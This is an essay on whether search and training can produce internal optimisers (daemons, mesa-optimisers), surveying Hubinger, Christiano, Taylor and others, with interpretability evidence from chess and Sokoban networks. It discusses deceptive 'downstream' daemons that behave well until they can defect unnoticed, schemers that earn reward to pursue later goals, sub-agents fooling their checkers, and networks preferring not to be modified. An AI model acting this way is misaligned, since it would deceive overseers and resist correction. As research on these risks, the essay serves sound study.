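Bostrom wrote that "agent-like behaviors" might arise from powerful search and planning as an unplanned consequence, so the whole program, rather than a separate agent generated by the search, might come to act like an agent. He concluded that in that case it would be better to design the system as an agent from the start, because programmers could then see more easily which criteria determined its output.

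Bostrom's scenario requires a search whose options include acquiring computers. A route planner that searches only among roads could get better at managing its search without ever acquiring more computers.

One reader of the book objected that ordinary search software is transparent. A constraint solver, for example, looks for an arrangement that satisfies a set of rules, such as a school timetable in which no teacher has two classes at once. The reader could pause a solver, examine its state and predict exactly what it would do next, even without knowing how the search would end. The reader was therefore fairly sure that no agent would emerge during such a search, and thought only less transparent searches, such as those using neural networks, could produce one.

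Being able to predict a system's next step gives little protection by itself, because someone who pauses a neural network can work out its next step too, which will probably be a multiplication. The constraint solver is reassuring because people understand what each step is for, and because its only options are timetable entries. A learned rule for choosing which entry to try next would be harder to understand, but it would still only choose among those entries.

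### Why a part would go beyond its job

A part that can affect the outside world also needs an objective that favors doing so. In Christiano's and Bostrom's examples, that objective is the part's assigned job. The two parts are trained or programmed to improve a result, which is total approval for the memory and the chance of finishing on time for the search planner. Neither objective requires the improvement to come from inside the machine.

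A part could also do harm because its job leaves out what the rest of the system is for. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a system that builds houses and starts a sub-agent that cares only about stairs. Splitting a task into subgoals may be the only efficient way to solve it, but the stairs should suit the house. If the sub-agent took account of everything that matters in a house, it would be a second house-builder, and splitting the task would have saved no work.

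The system therefore has to give the sub-agent a simpler objective and check the results. But the sub-agent might then do better by convincing the rest of the system that the stairs are good than by designing good stairs. Demski and Garrabrant also imagine a system that wants to save the world and starts a sub-agent to make money. The sub-agent might suggest plans that appear only to make money but would destroy the world to make more of it.

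Their house-builder has a goal, but a program that only draws house plans would face the same problem. A component that scored staircases without considering the rest of the house might propose one that filled the hall. This would be an ordinary design error, and the rest of the program could reject the drawing. The problem would be more serious if the component could predict how the program checked drawings and choose one that would pass.

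Demski and Garrabrant suggest the obvious remedy of searching only for ways to make stairs that don't create anything that cares about stairs. They think this becomes difficult when nobody knows how to divide the problem any further and the system has to rely on trial and error. A broad search might then find a solution that is itself an optimiser. For example, a search for a way to make pizza might find an optimiser whose goals are kneading dough and chopping ingredients. Mesa-optimisation raises the same concern about training.

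In an example from Arbital, an AI heavily optimises one of its internal systems, and a daemon takes over the AI and tries to maximise something that used to correlate with the amount of available memory. In a more modest version, training might select a component for keeping memory free. If open files had always taken up most of the memory, the component might come to aim at having few files open. Nobody would notice until the system started storing its data another way. The component would then close files that people needed while the memory filled up with other things.

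That component would be pursuing a goal nobody intended, but it would not have taken over the system. Taking over would require influence over much more than which files were open, and Arbital does not explain how an internal part would gain it. A commenter on *maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti daemon immune system* pointed out that low-level parts of the human brain, such as the visual system, never seem to attempt a takeover, and thought many powerful optimisers would likewise not create other optimisers. The visual system is only one example, and it has had limited opportunities to take over, but it is evidence that a complex mind can depend on specialised parts without having to fight them.

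### Arbital's conditions

According to Arbital, at least one of four conditions should hold wherever an advanced AI applies optimisation pressure. One is the rule that sub-agents inherit their maker's goals and safety properties. The other three are ways to avoid creating daemons at all.

The first is that the pressure is too weak to produce a daemon, and that people know this reliably. When Arbital published the article, probably in 2016, the pressure seemed too weak in all existing systems, but nobody could be sure. The article gives no way to measure how much pressure is enough to produce a daemon. Developers have since trained much larger networks for much longer, so the article's assessment of earlier systems is little help in judging current ones.

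The second condition is that the search covers a space too restricted to contain a daemon. A space that includes arbitrary programs fails this condition, since some of those programs will be optimisers. According to Arbital, a three-layer network with fewer than a trillion neurons and no loops would probably be safe however strongly it was optimised. In Christiano's controller, S passes its memory to itself at every step. This loop lets it spread a long calculation over many steps. The timetable solver easily meets the condition if its search rules are fixed.

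Limiting what a part can do is the most useful of the conditions for a host without goals, because the designers can impose the limit and the host doesn't have to understand anything. For example, they could let a memory manager choose which of a thousand records to delete, but not let it write new records or start a program. The manager then couldn't store a request that the user never made. But the memory would be less useful, because the manager also couldn't store a summary or the result of a calculation.

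The third condition is that the AI understands optimisation well enough to avoid creating anything outside itself that reasons. Banning particular kinds of daemon may not work, because the AI may settle on the most similar kind that the ban doesn't cover. A host without goals could understand daemons well and still have no reason to avoid creating them. Its designers would have to build in a check that rejected methods containing a daemon, which requires the sort of definition that Armstrong had trouble finding for sub-agents.

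### Would an efficient system suppress its daemons?

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, wrote two posts in February 2017 about whether a capable agent would have trouble with daemons. The first, *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, describes an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets itself, or it can simulate an alien civilisation and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens may supply a rocket that works but also carries robots to pursue the aliens' own aims.

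Taylor thought it would be odd for the agent to need the aliens' advice. The agent is running the simulation, so it should in principle be able to learn everything they work out. It could then ignore their message and choose the best design for itself, and the aliens would have no way to manipulate it.

The argument fails if the agent cannot access the aliens' knowledge. Taylor illustrated this with a hash function, which turns any string of characters into another string that is hard to predict. In the example, a design works only if its hash begins with 100 zeros. The agent can check any given design quickly, but a random guess would succeed about once in 10^30 attempts. If the aliens know one working design with the robots and one without, they can choose to reveal only the one with the robots. The agent can confirm that it works and may accept it, since a rocket with robots is better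 than no rocket.

Some commenters thought extracting a sub-agent's knowledge might take an unreasonable amount of time. One suggested comparing an exact method that takes 2^n steps with an approximate one that takes n². When n is 50, the exact method takes about 10^15 steps and the approximate one takes 2,500. An agent with time for only the second would have to rely on something it didn't fully understand.

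In the second post, *maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti daemon immune system*, Taylor accepted that the first argument was not true in general. Even the most efficient agents would have some daemons and would spend part of their resources suppressing them. Taylor compared this with cancer in whales. A cancer that takes over a whale leaves it unable to gather food. Any organism that lives as whales do needs defences against cancer, so these defences don't put whales at a disadvantage. Similarly, a daemon that took over an AI would need protection from its own daemons.

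Security could still take a lot of resources. Taylor asked what would happen if the world used 10% more resources for security against nations, each nation used 10% more for security against cities, and so on down to the parts of a cell. If the increases multiplied, seven levels would nearly double the total resources needed. Taylor wasn't sure that daemons would have this layered structure.

The immune-system argument does not apply directly to a host without goals. Taylor's agent suppresses daemons because they interfere with something it values, and a host without goals has no such reason to suppress them. One of Taylor's examples shows a similar weakness. An agent that runs on insecure hardware but cares only about an idealised mathematical world would develop defences against attacks possible in that world, but not against a daemon that exploited a fault in the real hardware, because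 such faults don't exist in the world it cares about.

Training or design could instead help suppress daemons. If a daemon makes a predictor less accurate, training for accuracy will tend to weaken or remove the daemon. But training does not protect against a part that predicts just as well during training and behaves differently afterwards.

Selecting for efficiency might provide more protection. In *Open question*, Christiano asked whether the smallest possible circuit that predicts something to a given accuracy could be a daemon. The circuit is just a set of logic gates, so the argument does not rely on a host with goals. Suppose a daemon predicts well because it has worked out that good predictors survive. A smaller circuit could leave out that reasoning and simply predict, so it would have no step for deciding whether to keep predicting well.

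Wei Dai replied with the comparison to evolution. Humans might have found it too hard to work out how every action would affect their number of descendants, so simpler aims, such as eating tasty food and making friends, worked better. A minimal circuit might contain similar aims and keep pursuing them when they no longer helped.

Christiano agreed and distinguished two kinds of daemon. An "upstream" daemon pursues something that normally leads to good performance, as Wei Dai's humans do. A "downstream" daemon performs well as a means to something else, such as survival. The efficiency argument applies only to downstream daemons. Even for those, Christiano later found it reasonably convincing that the smallest circuit might itself contain a learning process, which could produce a deceptive optimiser.

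Christiano thought upstream daemons were much more likely than downstream ones but also much easier to deal with, because people can test a system in a wider range of situations. The component that closes files is an upstream daemon. Someone could expose its mistaken aim by filling the memory with something other than files and watching what the component did. A downstream daemon would be harder to catch, because it would have a reason to behave well until it found a chance to defect unnoticed.

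## Why training might put an optimiser inside a network

Nobody can compute the smallest circuit that makes good predictions, so engineers use gradient descent instead. Hubinger and colleagues tried to work out when gradient descent would produce a mesa-optimiser, a network that itself runs a search.

### A whole network or part of one

As Hubinger and colleagues warned, a mesa-optimiser is the whole network, not a smaller agent inside it. Part of a network has to meet further conditions to count as a sub-agent. For example, a network that learns to predict the next move in records of chess games might come to search for winning moves, because strong players choose them. But if the record shows a beginner about to lose a queen, the network should predict the blunder. The search for winning moves would then be only one part of the network, and its objective would differ from the network's.

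An investigator who wanted to call this part a sub-agent would first have to find its boundary, which may be hard because the same neurons can contribute to many calculations. They would also have to show that the part's output changes when the expected results change, and that the rest of the network uses that output. The chess search might pass these tests, but it would be as limited a sub-agent as the chess engine in a browser.

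Hubinger and colleagues' argument is about why a network would search at all, so it applies to both cases. It does not explain why a search would have a boundary around it or an objective that refers to the outside world.

### Tuning in advance or searching on the spot

A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training doesn't need to produce a search. Chess has too many positions for a few rules to cover. In 2019 the best chess programs combined a trained network with a search written by programmers. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something similar to play well. But AlphaGo's network plays Go at a high level without the program's usual search, which suggests that a network can play well using learned responses alone.

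Hubinger and colleagues measured both kinds of work in bits. One bit of optimisation halves the remaining options, so picking one option out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Training can do this work in advance by tuning the network's responses, or it can produce a network that does the work itself when it meets a problem. They described the choice with a toy model:

x* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ]

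N is the number of different situations the network has to handle. P is the total optimisation that training supplies, in bits, and is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The network does x bits of search in each situation, and f(x) is the part of P needed to produce a network that can do this. The rest, P − f(x), goes into tuning, spread over all N situations. The best amount of search, x*, maximises the total optimisation each situation gets.

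Suppose that P = 1000 and f(x) = 10x², so each extra bit of search uses more of P than the last. At x bits, a small increase in search removes 20x/N bits of tuning per situation for every bit it adds. More search is worthwhile until that loss reaches 1 bit, so x* = N/20, up to a limit of x = 10, where producing the search uses all of P.

| Situations (N) | Search (x*) | Tuning per situation | Total | Total without search |
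|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

With 20 situations, search makes almost no difference. With 200, a network that searches gets twice as much optimisation per situation as one that relies on tuning. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows f(x) for a real network.

The model makes several assumptions:

1. Every situation needs a completely different response, so tuning for one is useless in the others.
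2. The cost of producing a search does not depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues' reason is that a search works in much the same way everywhere.
3. A bit of search is worth as much as a bit of tuning, and the network can apply all its search to the situation it is in.
4. Training finds the best division between tuning and search.

The first assumption is the most doubtful, because a network's tuning carries over between similar situations. Hubinger and colleagues admit that N is vague because people could divide the same environment into situations in different ways.

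In the model, more training on the same tasks makes search less important. If P rises to 10,000 while N stays at 100, the best amount of search is still 5 bits, but tuning rises from 7.5 bits per situation to 97.5. The argument for mesa-optimisation therefore depends on developers making training more varied as well as longer, which developers of general-purpose models have good reason to do.

Theorems about competent agents support a related but weaker claim. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) describes a 2025 result by Richens and colleagues about agents that can observe their whole environment and always respond in the same way to the same situation and goal. If such an agent does well enough on every goal in a sufficiently rich family of multi-step tasks, it must contain a good model of how its actions change the environment. But on a simple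 task, an agent may succeed by always taking the same action, without predicting anything.

A network that can already predict the results of its actions has one of the main components of a search. But a model of the environment is not a search by itself, and the agents in the theorem receive their goals from outside.

### Small steps, short programs and memory

Gradient descent can miss a good network if all the similar networks are bad. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of reachability. To produce a network that searches, training needs a path of small changes, nearly all of which improve the score. A search has to propose options, predict their results and compare them, and a network that can do only one of these things may perform no better than a network that can do none.

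To include this difficulty in the toy model, suppose training must use 600 bits before a search works at all, so that f(x) = 600 + 10x² for any network that searches. With 100 situations, the best network that searches gets 6.5 bits per situation, while pure tuning gives 10. With 200 situations, the figures are about 6.3 and 5, so search is again the better choice. But gradient descent would still have to make the first 600 bits' worth of changes without improving the score, unless those changes were useful for something else. A model of the environment might be useful in this way, since it can improve predictions before the network uses it to search.

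Training also tends to favour simple solutions, and a search can be a compact way to produce complicated behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a single long maze. If the route has 10,000 left-or-right turns, listing them takes 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters of text. A program that solves any maze can be shorter. A training method that strongly favoured short programs might therefore produce a general maze-solver from just one maze.

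A penalty on computing time has the opposite effect, because a network that has to answer quickly benefits from responses worked out during training. Memory makes search easier, as in Christiano's robot controller. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues called a network that stored information between episodes "completely hypothetical", but many AI agents now keep notes from one task to the next, usually in files outside the network.

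Large language models meet some of these conditions better than others. They are very large, and their training is extremely varied and involves predicting people, who often search for good options themselves. But a typical language model performs a fixed number of steps for each word fragment it produces, which limits how far it can search before writing something down. It can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back.

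Developers can influence several of the conditions. Hubinger and colleagues suggest building many narrow systems instead of one general system, which keeps N small for each. Developers can also supply a hand-written search, so that the network gains less by learning its own. Neither measure guarantees that a network won't learn to search, and the first may be expensive if customers want one system that does everything.

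### What became of the minimal-circuit conjecture

Hubinger and colleagues based a "speculative conjecture" on the idea that speed discourages search. They conjectured that a circuit cannot be a mesa-optimiser if it solves a problem with the fewest possible logic gates, or the fewest possible layers of gates. Such a circuit has no loops, so each step of a search needs its own gates. A circuit that computed the answer without searching would seem to need fewer gates.

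For some problems, however, there may be no small circuit that finds the answer without searching. A circuit that stored a separate route for every maze on a 20-by-20 grid would be astronomically large, while one that ran a standard route-finding method would need a modest number of gates. The smallest circuit might use some cleverer method that nobody would call a search, but there is no general reason to expect that such a method exists.

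Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (September 2019) argues informally against a version of the conjecture. It considers a possibility that Christiano came to find reasonably convincing, that the smallest circuit could contain a learning process. Some problems may be so varied that the smallest circuit solves them by searching for a good policy each time, and one of those policies could be deceptive. The argument assumes that such a search can produce deception, so it does not settle how often deception would occur.

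Nobody has proved the conjecture, and it now looks too strong. A weaker version might hold for problems with direct solutions that need little computation, but search was least likely for those problems anyway. Gradient descent also does not find the smallest circuit, so even a proof would have little bearing on the networks that engineers train.

### What the search would aim at

Programmers choose the objective that guides training, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base objective. If the trained network runs a search of its own, the objective of that search is the mesa-objective, which the programmers don't choose. Training tests only the network's outputs, so it can produce any mesa-objective that leads to good outputs on the training examples.

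Suppose a network gets a reward for reaching doors in a maze, and all the doors are red. A network that aims for doors and one that aims for red things get the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the first goes to a door and the second to a chair. Hubinger and colleagues call the second network pseudo-aligned. It may still navigate very well, but towards the wrong object.

More data doesn't always solve this problem. In another of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The reward comes when the lamp lights up, so a careful observer could tell that it depends on the lamp and not the button. But a network whose goal is to press the button behaves exactly like one whose goal is to light the lamp, so training can't select between them based on behaviour.

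Training may favour the wrong objective because it is easier to use. Wei Dai suggested this about human aims such as eating tasty food. A network with a simple substitute objective can use its computing time to make plans instead of working out what is worth planning for. A penalty on computing time could therefore make mesa-optimisers rarer but also make those that did arise more likely to have the wrong objective.

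The order in which training builds a network's abilities may add to the problem. A cleaning robot has to learn how its movements affect dust before it can benefit from knowing why people want less dust. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a network to become good at pursuing substitute objectives first, and perhaps to acquire the intended one later. For example, a robot that aims to fill its vacuum cleaner with dust will clean floors well until it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil.

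For a network trained only to predict, the base objective is accuracy. A search inside it would have to improve predictions enough to be worth the computation, as the search for winning moves does in the chess example. Training would not directly reward the network for making the outside world more predictable, because its outputs don't change the recorded answers.

### Parts that preserve themselves

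In the cases so far, a search appears because it improves the network's score, but training might also preserve a part that makes the score worse. In *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020), the researcher John Wentworth illustrated this with a ball rolling down a landscape with a huge number of dimensions. The ball stands for gradient descent, which follows the local slope and cannot detect a steep drop behind a small bump.

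At first, the bumps beside the ball's path are there by chance. When two bumps push the ball in different directions, the one with more effect goes on steering it. Over time the ball tends to end up beside bumps that are good at steering it, including away from other bumps. Eventually it rolls along a narrow, winding valley with high walls and hardly descends at all, even though much lower ground is nearby. Wentworth calls the pattern that keeps it there a demon. One of his real examples is genes that are passed on to more than their fair share of offspring, even when they harm the animal that carries them.

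A writer using the name DaemonicSigil soon produced a working example in *Tessellating Hills* (2020). The program uses gradient descent to lower this function:

L(x) = −x₀ + ε Σ xⱼ · sⱼ(x)

x is a list of 17 numbers, x₀ to x₁₆, ε is a small constant, and the sum runs from j = 1 to 16. Each sⱼ is a repeating pattern of hills made from random waves. The obvious way to lower L is to keep increasing x₀, but each other number xⱼ controls the height of its own pattern sⱼ. If s₇ happens to push x₇ upward, the pattern becomes stronger and pushes harder.

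For about the first 2,500 steps, x₀ rose steadily and the other numbers wandered. Then a combination of patterns began to reinforce itself and grew rapidly. By about step 4,000 it was strong enough to trap the search in a valley, and x₀ stopped rising.

This is a case of training preserving something that obstructs it. However, the patterns reinforce themselves without being goal-directed. They don't predict anything or compare options, and they would not persist in another way if somebody blocked the first. DaemonicSigil also chose a function in which each pattern controls its own strength, and nobody has shown that training ordinary networks involves such a feedback loop.

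Training for accuracy tends to remove any part of a network that makes predictions worse, which seemed to protect a host without goals. This protection would be less reliable if training did put an optimiser inside the network, because gradient descent can remove the optimiser only if it can find a series of small improvements that leads away from it.

### Habits without a goal

Much of the opposition to the mesa-optimisation argument concerns tuning, the other term in the toy model. Alex Turner argued that a network trained with rewards need not try to get reward, because reward is a signal that strengthens whatever calculations led to it. In his example, a robot is rewarded for putting away rubbish. Training might strengthen a rule that makes the robot reach out whenever its camera shows rubbish nearby. The robot would then earn a high reward without representing reward or considering the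 future.

The objection is strong against inferring a network's goal from its training objective. It doesn't rule out other kinds of goals, because training could also strengthen calculations that involve planning. A robot that works in thousands of different buildings might do better if it could plan a route to rubbish it can't see yet.

Some people have also argued that a capable network will probably have a goal its developers did not intend. Many different long-term goals would give a network a reason to behave well in training, so that it could pursue them later, but only a few goals match what the developers intended. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised this argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024).

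Belrose and Pope replied that similar counting would prove that neural networks never generalise. Of the ways to match the training examples, vastly more give nonsense on other inputs than give sensible answers, yet trained networks usually give sensible answers. They also rejected the picture of a network as a planning machine into which training inserts a goal. In their view, a goal is a description of how a system tends to behave, and training shapes that behaviour directly.

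Their reply is convincing against simple counting arguments. But networks give sensible answers on new examples because training favours general solutions over long lists of special cases, and Hubinger and colleagues' argument from compression relies on the same tendency. It is still unclear whether the general solution to a given set of tasks is a search or a large collection of flexible heuristics that would be hard to distinguish from a search.

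*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (2026) gives a more direct reason to expect planning. Reinforcement learning usually rewards results, so it strengthens reasoning that is good at producing them. A comment in *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* points out that this is the developers' choice, and that they could reward a good result only when the model reached it by acceptable reasoning.

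### Which patterns training strengthens

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) treats a network's behaviour as the product of many "cognitive patterns", which are calculations that influence what the network does. A pattern might be a habit, such as Turner's rule for grabbing rubbish, or a goal, such as a tendency to choose whatever leads to more reward. Researchers could measure a pattern's influence by disabling it and seeing how much the probabilities of the network's actions change. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that this vocabulary could help alignment research because it corresponds more closely to how training works.

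A pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen it. If a coding model is rewarded for passing tests and for getting high grades from a second model, three kinds of motivation could earn it the highest possible reward.

A fitness-seeker wants the reward itself, or something closely connected with being reinforced in training and deployed. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that people who find reward-seeking plausible should take closely related motives equally seriously. A schemer wants something it can get only later, such as a world full of paperclips, and earns reward to stay influential until then. The last possibility is a "kludge" of separate motives, such as wanting to pass tests when there are tests and to please the grader when there is one. It can also include habits that have nothing to do with consequences.

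Since all three earn the same reward, something other than reward must determine which one training produces. A single general goal may take fewer parameters to store than a long list of motives, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. New tasks also count against kludges, because a model without a suitable habit may still be able to work out what would earn a reward. But habits are faster to use, which favours kludges, and if developers use only a handful of ways to calculate reward, one motive for each could be enough.

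Under the framework, something counts as a motivation if describing it that way helps to predict behaviour, so even "an opening bracket should have a closing bracket" qualifies. The framework therefore explains why training might favour goal-like behaviour, but leaves open whether that behaviour comes from an optimiser searching inside the network.

### Why variety matters again

*Physics of RL* (2026) models part of this argument mathematically. In each training environment, a network either reasons about what will earn a reward (reward-seeking) or uses a local skill that works there. Both approaches improve with practice, and some of that improvement carries over to other environments. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it works better from the start and the local skill improves slowly, or if it improves much faster than the local skill.

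Training in more environments favours whichever approach carries over better from one to another. Suppose computing power allows 100 updates, and each update strengthens a successful approach by 1 unit in the environment where the model used it. A general approach also gains 0.1 units in every other environment, while a local skill gains nothing elsewhere. If all 100 updates happen in one environment, both approaches can reach 100 units there. If each of 100 environments gets one update, each local skill reaches 1 unit and the general approach reaches 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 units in every environment.

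In the full model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training includes enough environments. The rarer it is at first, the more environments this takes, and the relationship is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. Simulations with less uniform environments gave a similar result, as long as reward-seeking had an advantage on average and transferred between environments at least as well as local skills.

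The model's conclusion depends largely on these conditions. The model also assumes that local skills don't help with reward-seeking and vice versa, which *Physics of RL* itself calls probably unrealistic. One commenter noted that arithmetic also carries over to many environments but isn't a form of reward-seeking. Varied training may therefore favour general abilities without favouring general goals.

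Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The researchers tested it on different models and training procedures, so it has more empirical support than the earlier toy models. Evidence that training increases reward-seeking is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found an increase during the training of an OpenAI model, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find one in the open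 model Olmo 3.

Hubinger and colleagues' toy model and Apollo Research's framework both predict that variety matters, but for different reasons. In the toy model, training across varied environments can't tune a network closely enough to each one, so the network does better by working out its own response. In Apollo Research's framework, many environments reinforce a general trait at once. That trait could be search, but it could equally be a habit of checking one's work.

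The order of events may matter as much as variety. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes how a strategy that a model happens to try early can get stronger and displace the alternatives. A coding model that gets caught cheating a few times might stop trying to cheat, and so never discover a subtler method that would have earned more reward. Two networks with the same training objective could then end up with different motives, or one could end up with a goal and the other with a set of habits.

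### How far ahead a learned goal would look

A goal that ends with the current task is much less worrying than an open-ended one, which continues afterwards. In an online discussion in February 2026, one participant thought that training was very unlikely to produce an open-ended goal. Such a goal would have to last beyond the episode in which the network earned its reward, do better than simpler habits on the training tasks, and survive any penalty for wasted computation.

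Others replied that many training objectives have no natural end. A network that learns to "be helpful" or to keep users engaged can always do more. They also suggested that a network able to understand its own training might develop preferences about its future, such as not being modified. The first participant found this plausible but vague, since a network might resist modification only to finish its current task.

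An objective with no natural end need not extend beyond the episode. A network could try to be as helpful as possible in a conversation and have no preference about what happens afterwards, because nothing that happened after a conversation affected its reward. The schemer is harder to rule out. Its goal lies far in the future, but it earns reward now because it has worked out that doing so will help it later. Training does not reward it for looking far ahead, but penalises it only through the extra computing time that the reasoning takes.

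## Evidence of planning and goals in trained networks

Experiments are needed to establish whether a particular network contains a search process, even when there are theoretical reasons to think one would improve its score. The clearest evidence comes from networks that play games, because experimenters know the rules and can work out which future moves to look for. Language models are harder to study, and results are less consistent.

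### A chess network that looks ahead

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a trained network with a search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. The network processes a position once and gives every legal move a probability, yet it reaches a rating of more than 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. It could be choosing moves by recognising patterns, such as a knight that attacks two pieces at once, or by working out what will happen in later moves.

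The network has 15 layers. When it processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every square on the board. Jenner and colleagues tested these activations with a technique called activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle, then on a copy with one small change that strongly affected the network's choice of move. They then repeated the first run but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the second run. If the correct move became much less likely, the network must have been using the information in the original activations.

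In one puzzle, White gives up a knight, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate. The square where the rook would later land affected the network's choice of the knight move. Across about 22,500 puzzles, patching the square of the player's second move in layer 10 had an average effect large enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential square with no special role would have cut it only to about 37%.

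Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts one fact from a network's activations. It identified the player's second move 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a copy of the network with random parameters, so the probe wasn't computing the move itself.

They chose hard puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version didn't, so the results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also followed a single line of play in each puzzle, whereas a search has to compare several. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found some evidence that the network does compare lines. When Cruz disturbed the squares that mattered for one line, the network often chose another. Cruz also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves,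 but they were weak and depended heavily on the type of position.

The network may find the right move and still play a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. The researchers collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the winning move but the final output was a different, usually quieter, move. The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. When the researchers reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of them. So part of a network can look ahead successfully, yet a tendency toward safe moves can override its result in the final output.

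This network's training matters to the question of systems without goals because nobody rewarded the network itself for winning games. It learned from games that an earlier network had played with the help of a search program, and was trained to predict which moves the search would favour and who would win. This is close to the imagined network that studies records of chess games and comes to look for winning moves because strong players choose them. Learning to predict the choices of a search was enough to produce look-ahead, though Jenner and colleagues caution that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly.

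### Reading and editing a plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game through reinforcement learning over 250 million moves. The network had no built-in model of the game and no built-in planning program. The network runs its three layers three times before each move and carries a memory from one move to the next.

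Each square of the grid has 32 activations in every layer. Bush and colleagues trained probes to read from them whether the network would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. There are five possible answers (up, down, left, right and never), and the probe gives each one a score:

l_k = w_k · g

Here g is the list of 32 activations and w_k is a list of 32 weights for answer k. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The probe picks the answer with the highest score. Repeating this for every square gives a map of arrows, which usually form connected routes from boxes to targets.

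A probe can also find information that a network never uses. To check for this, Bush and colleagues edited the activations by adding the weights for the answer they wanted:

g′ = g + w_k

Suppose a square had only two activations, g = (0.5, 0.2), and the probe's weights were (1, 0) for "up" and (0, 1) for "left". The scores would be 0.5 and 0.2, so the probe would output "up". Adding the "left" weights to g gives (0.5, 1.2), which changes the output to "left". If the network uses these activations as its plan, it should also push the box left.

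The researchers built levels in which a box could reach its target by a short route or a long one. The unedited network took the short route. They then edited the network to mark the short route as "never" and point the box toward the long one. With these edits in the last layer, the network solved the level by the long route 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random edits of similar size. When they edited the network's own walking route instead, the figures were 98.8% for the targeted edits and 27.8% for random ones.

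The plans improved when the network had more time. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps, the arrows better predicted what it would later do. In some levels the plan began with an obvious route, then changed to a longer one because something was in the way. This suggests that the network evaluates its plans, but these are individual examples and weaker evidence than the editing experiments.

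Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of the same design and could read its box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, even though each step lowered its score by 0.1 points. Its plan changed 60% faster while it was circling. They concluded that the circling gave the network time to compute. This is a very small example of something Bostrom worried about, a system that acts on its surroundings to get more computation.

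They tentatively concluded that the network did not search, because they couldn't find any place where it compared the values of rival plans. But *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, traces the plan to 59 groups of activations, called path channels, that directly store future movements. The network starts routes at both the boxes and the targets and extends them a few squares at a time. Obstacles add negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. If two routes compete, each weakens the other until the stronger one wins. Clearing the memory in the path channels reduced the network's success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels.

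The 2025 paper describes this network as an agentic mesa-optimiser. The network's values also differ slightly from what training rewarded. Training deducted points for every step, but the path channels don't record the length of a route. The network usually takes short routes only because they connect first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately.

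The network meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimiser only if positive numbers spreading out from the targets count as an explicitly represented objective. If they do, ordinary reward training has produced a mesa-optimiser with about 1.3 million parameters, far fewer than a language model has. Its objective concerns boxes on a grid and doesn't extend beyond the end of the level.

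### An optimiser that fits a sequence

A different kind of optimiser could arise in a network that only predicts. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald and colleagues, 2023) hypothesises that a transformer (the type of network used in most language models) trained to predict the next item in a sequence learns to fit a small model of its own to the sequence while processing it.

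Suppose the sequence so far is 1, 2, 4. In a simple model, each number is Φ times the one before. If Φ starts at 0 and the error is half the sum of the squared mistakes, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves Φ to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and so on toward 2. The prediction for the next number, 4Φ, goes from 0 to 4, 6 and 7 and approaches 8. According to the hypothesis, the transformer does something like this with its activations, while its parameters stay fixed.

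Such a network would be a mesa-optimiser, because it looks for the value of Φ that scores best on an internal objective. But that objective is only to fit numbers that have already appeared. The network cannot change those numbers, so the objective gives it no reason to influence anything else. The 2025 Sokoban paper likewise says that this kind of optimisation is not agentic behaviour.

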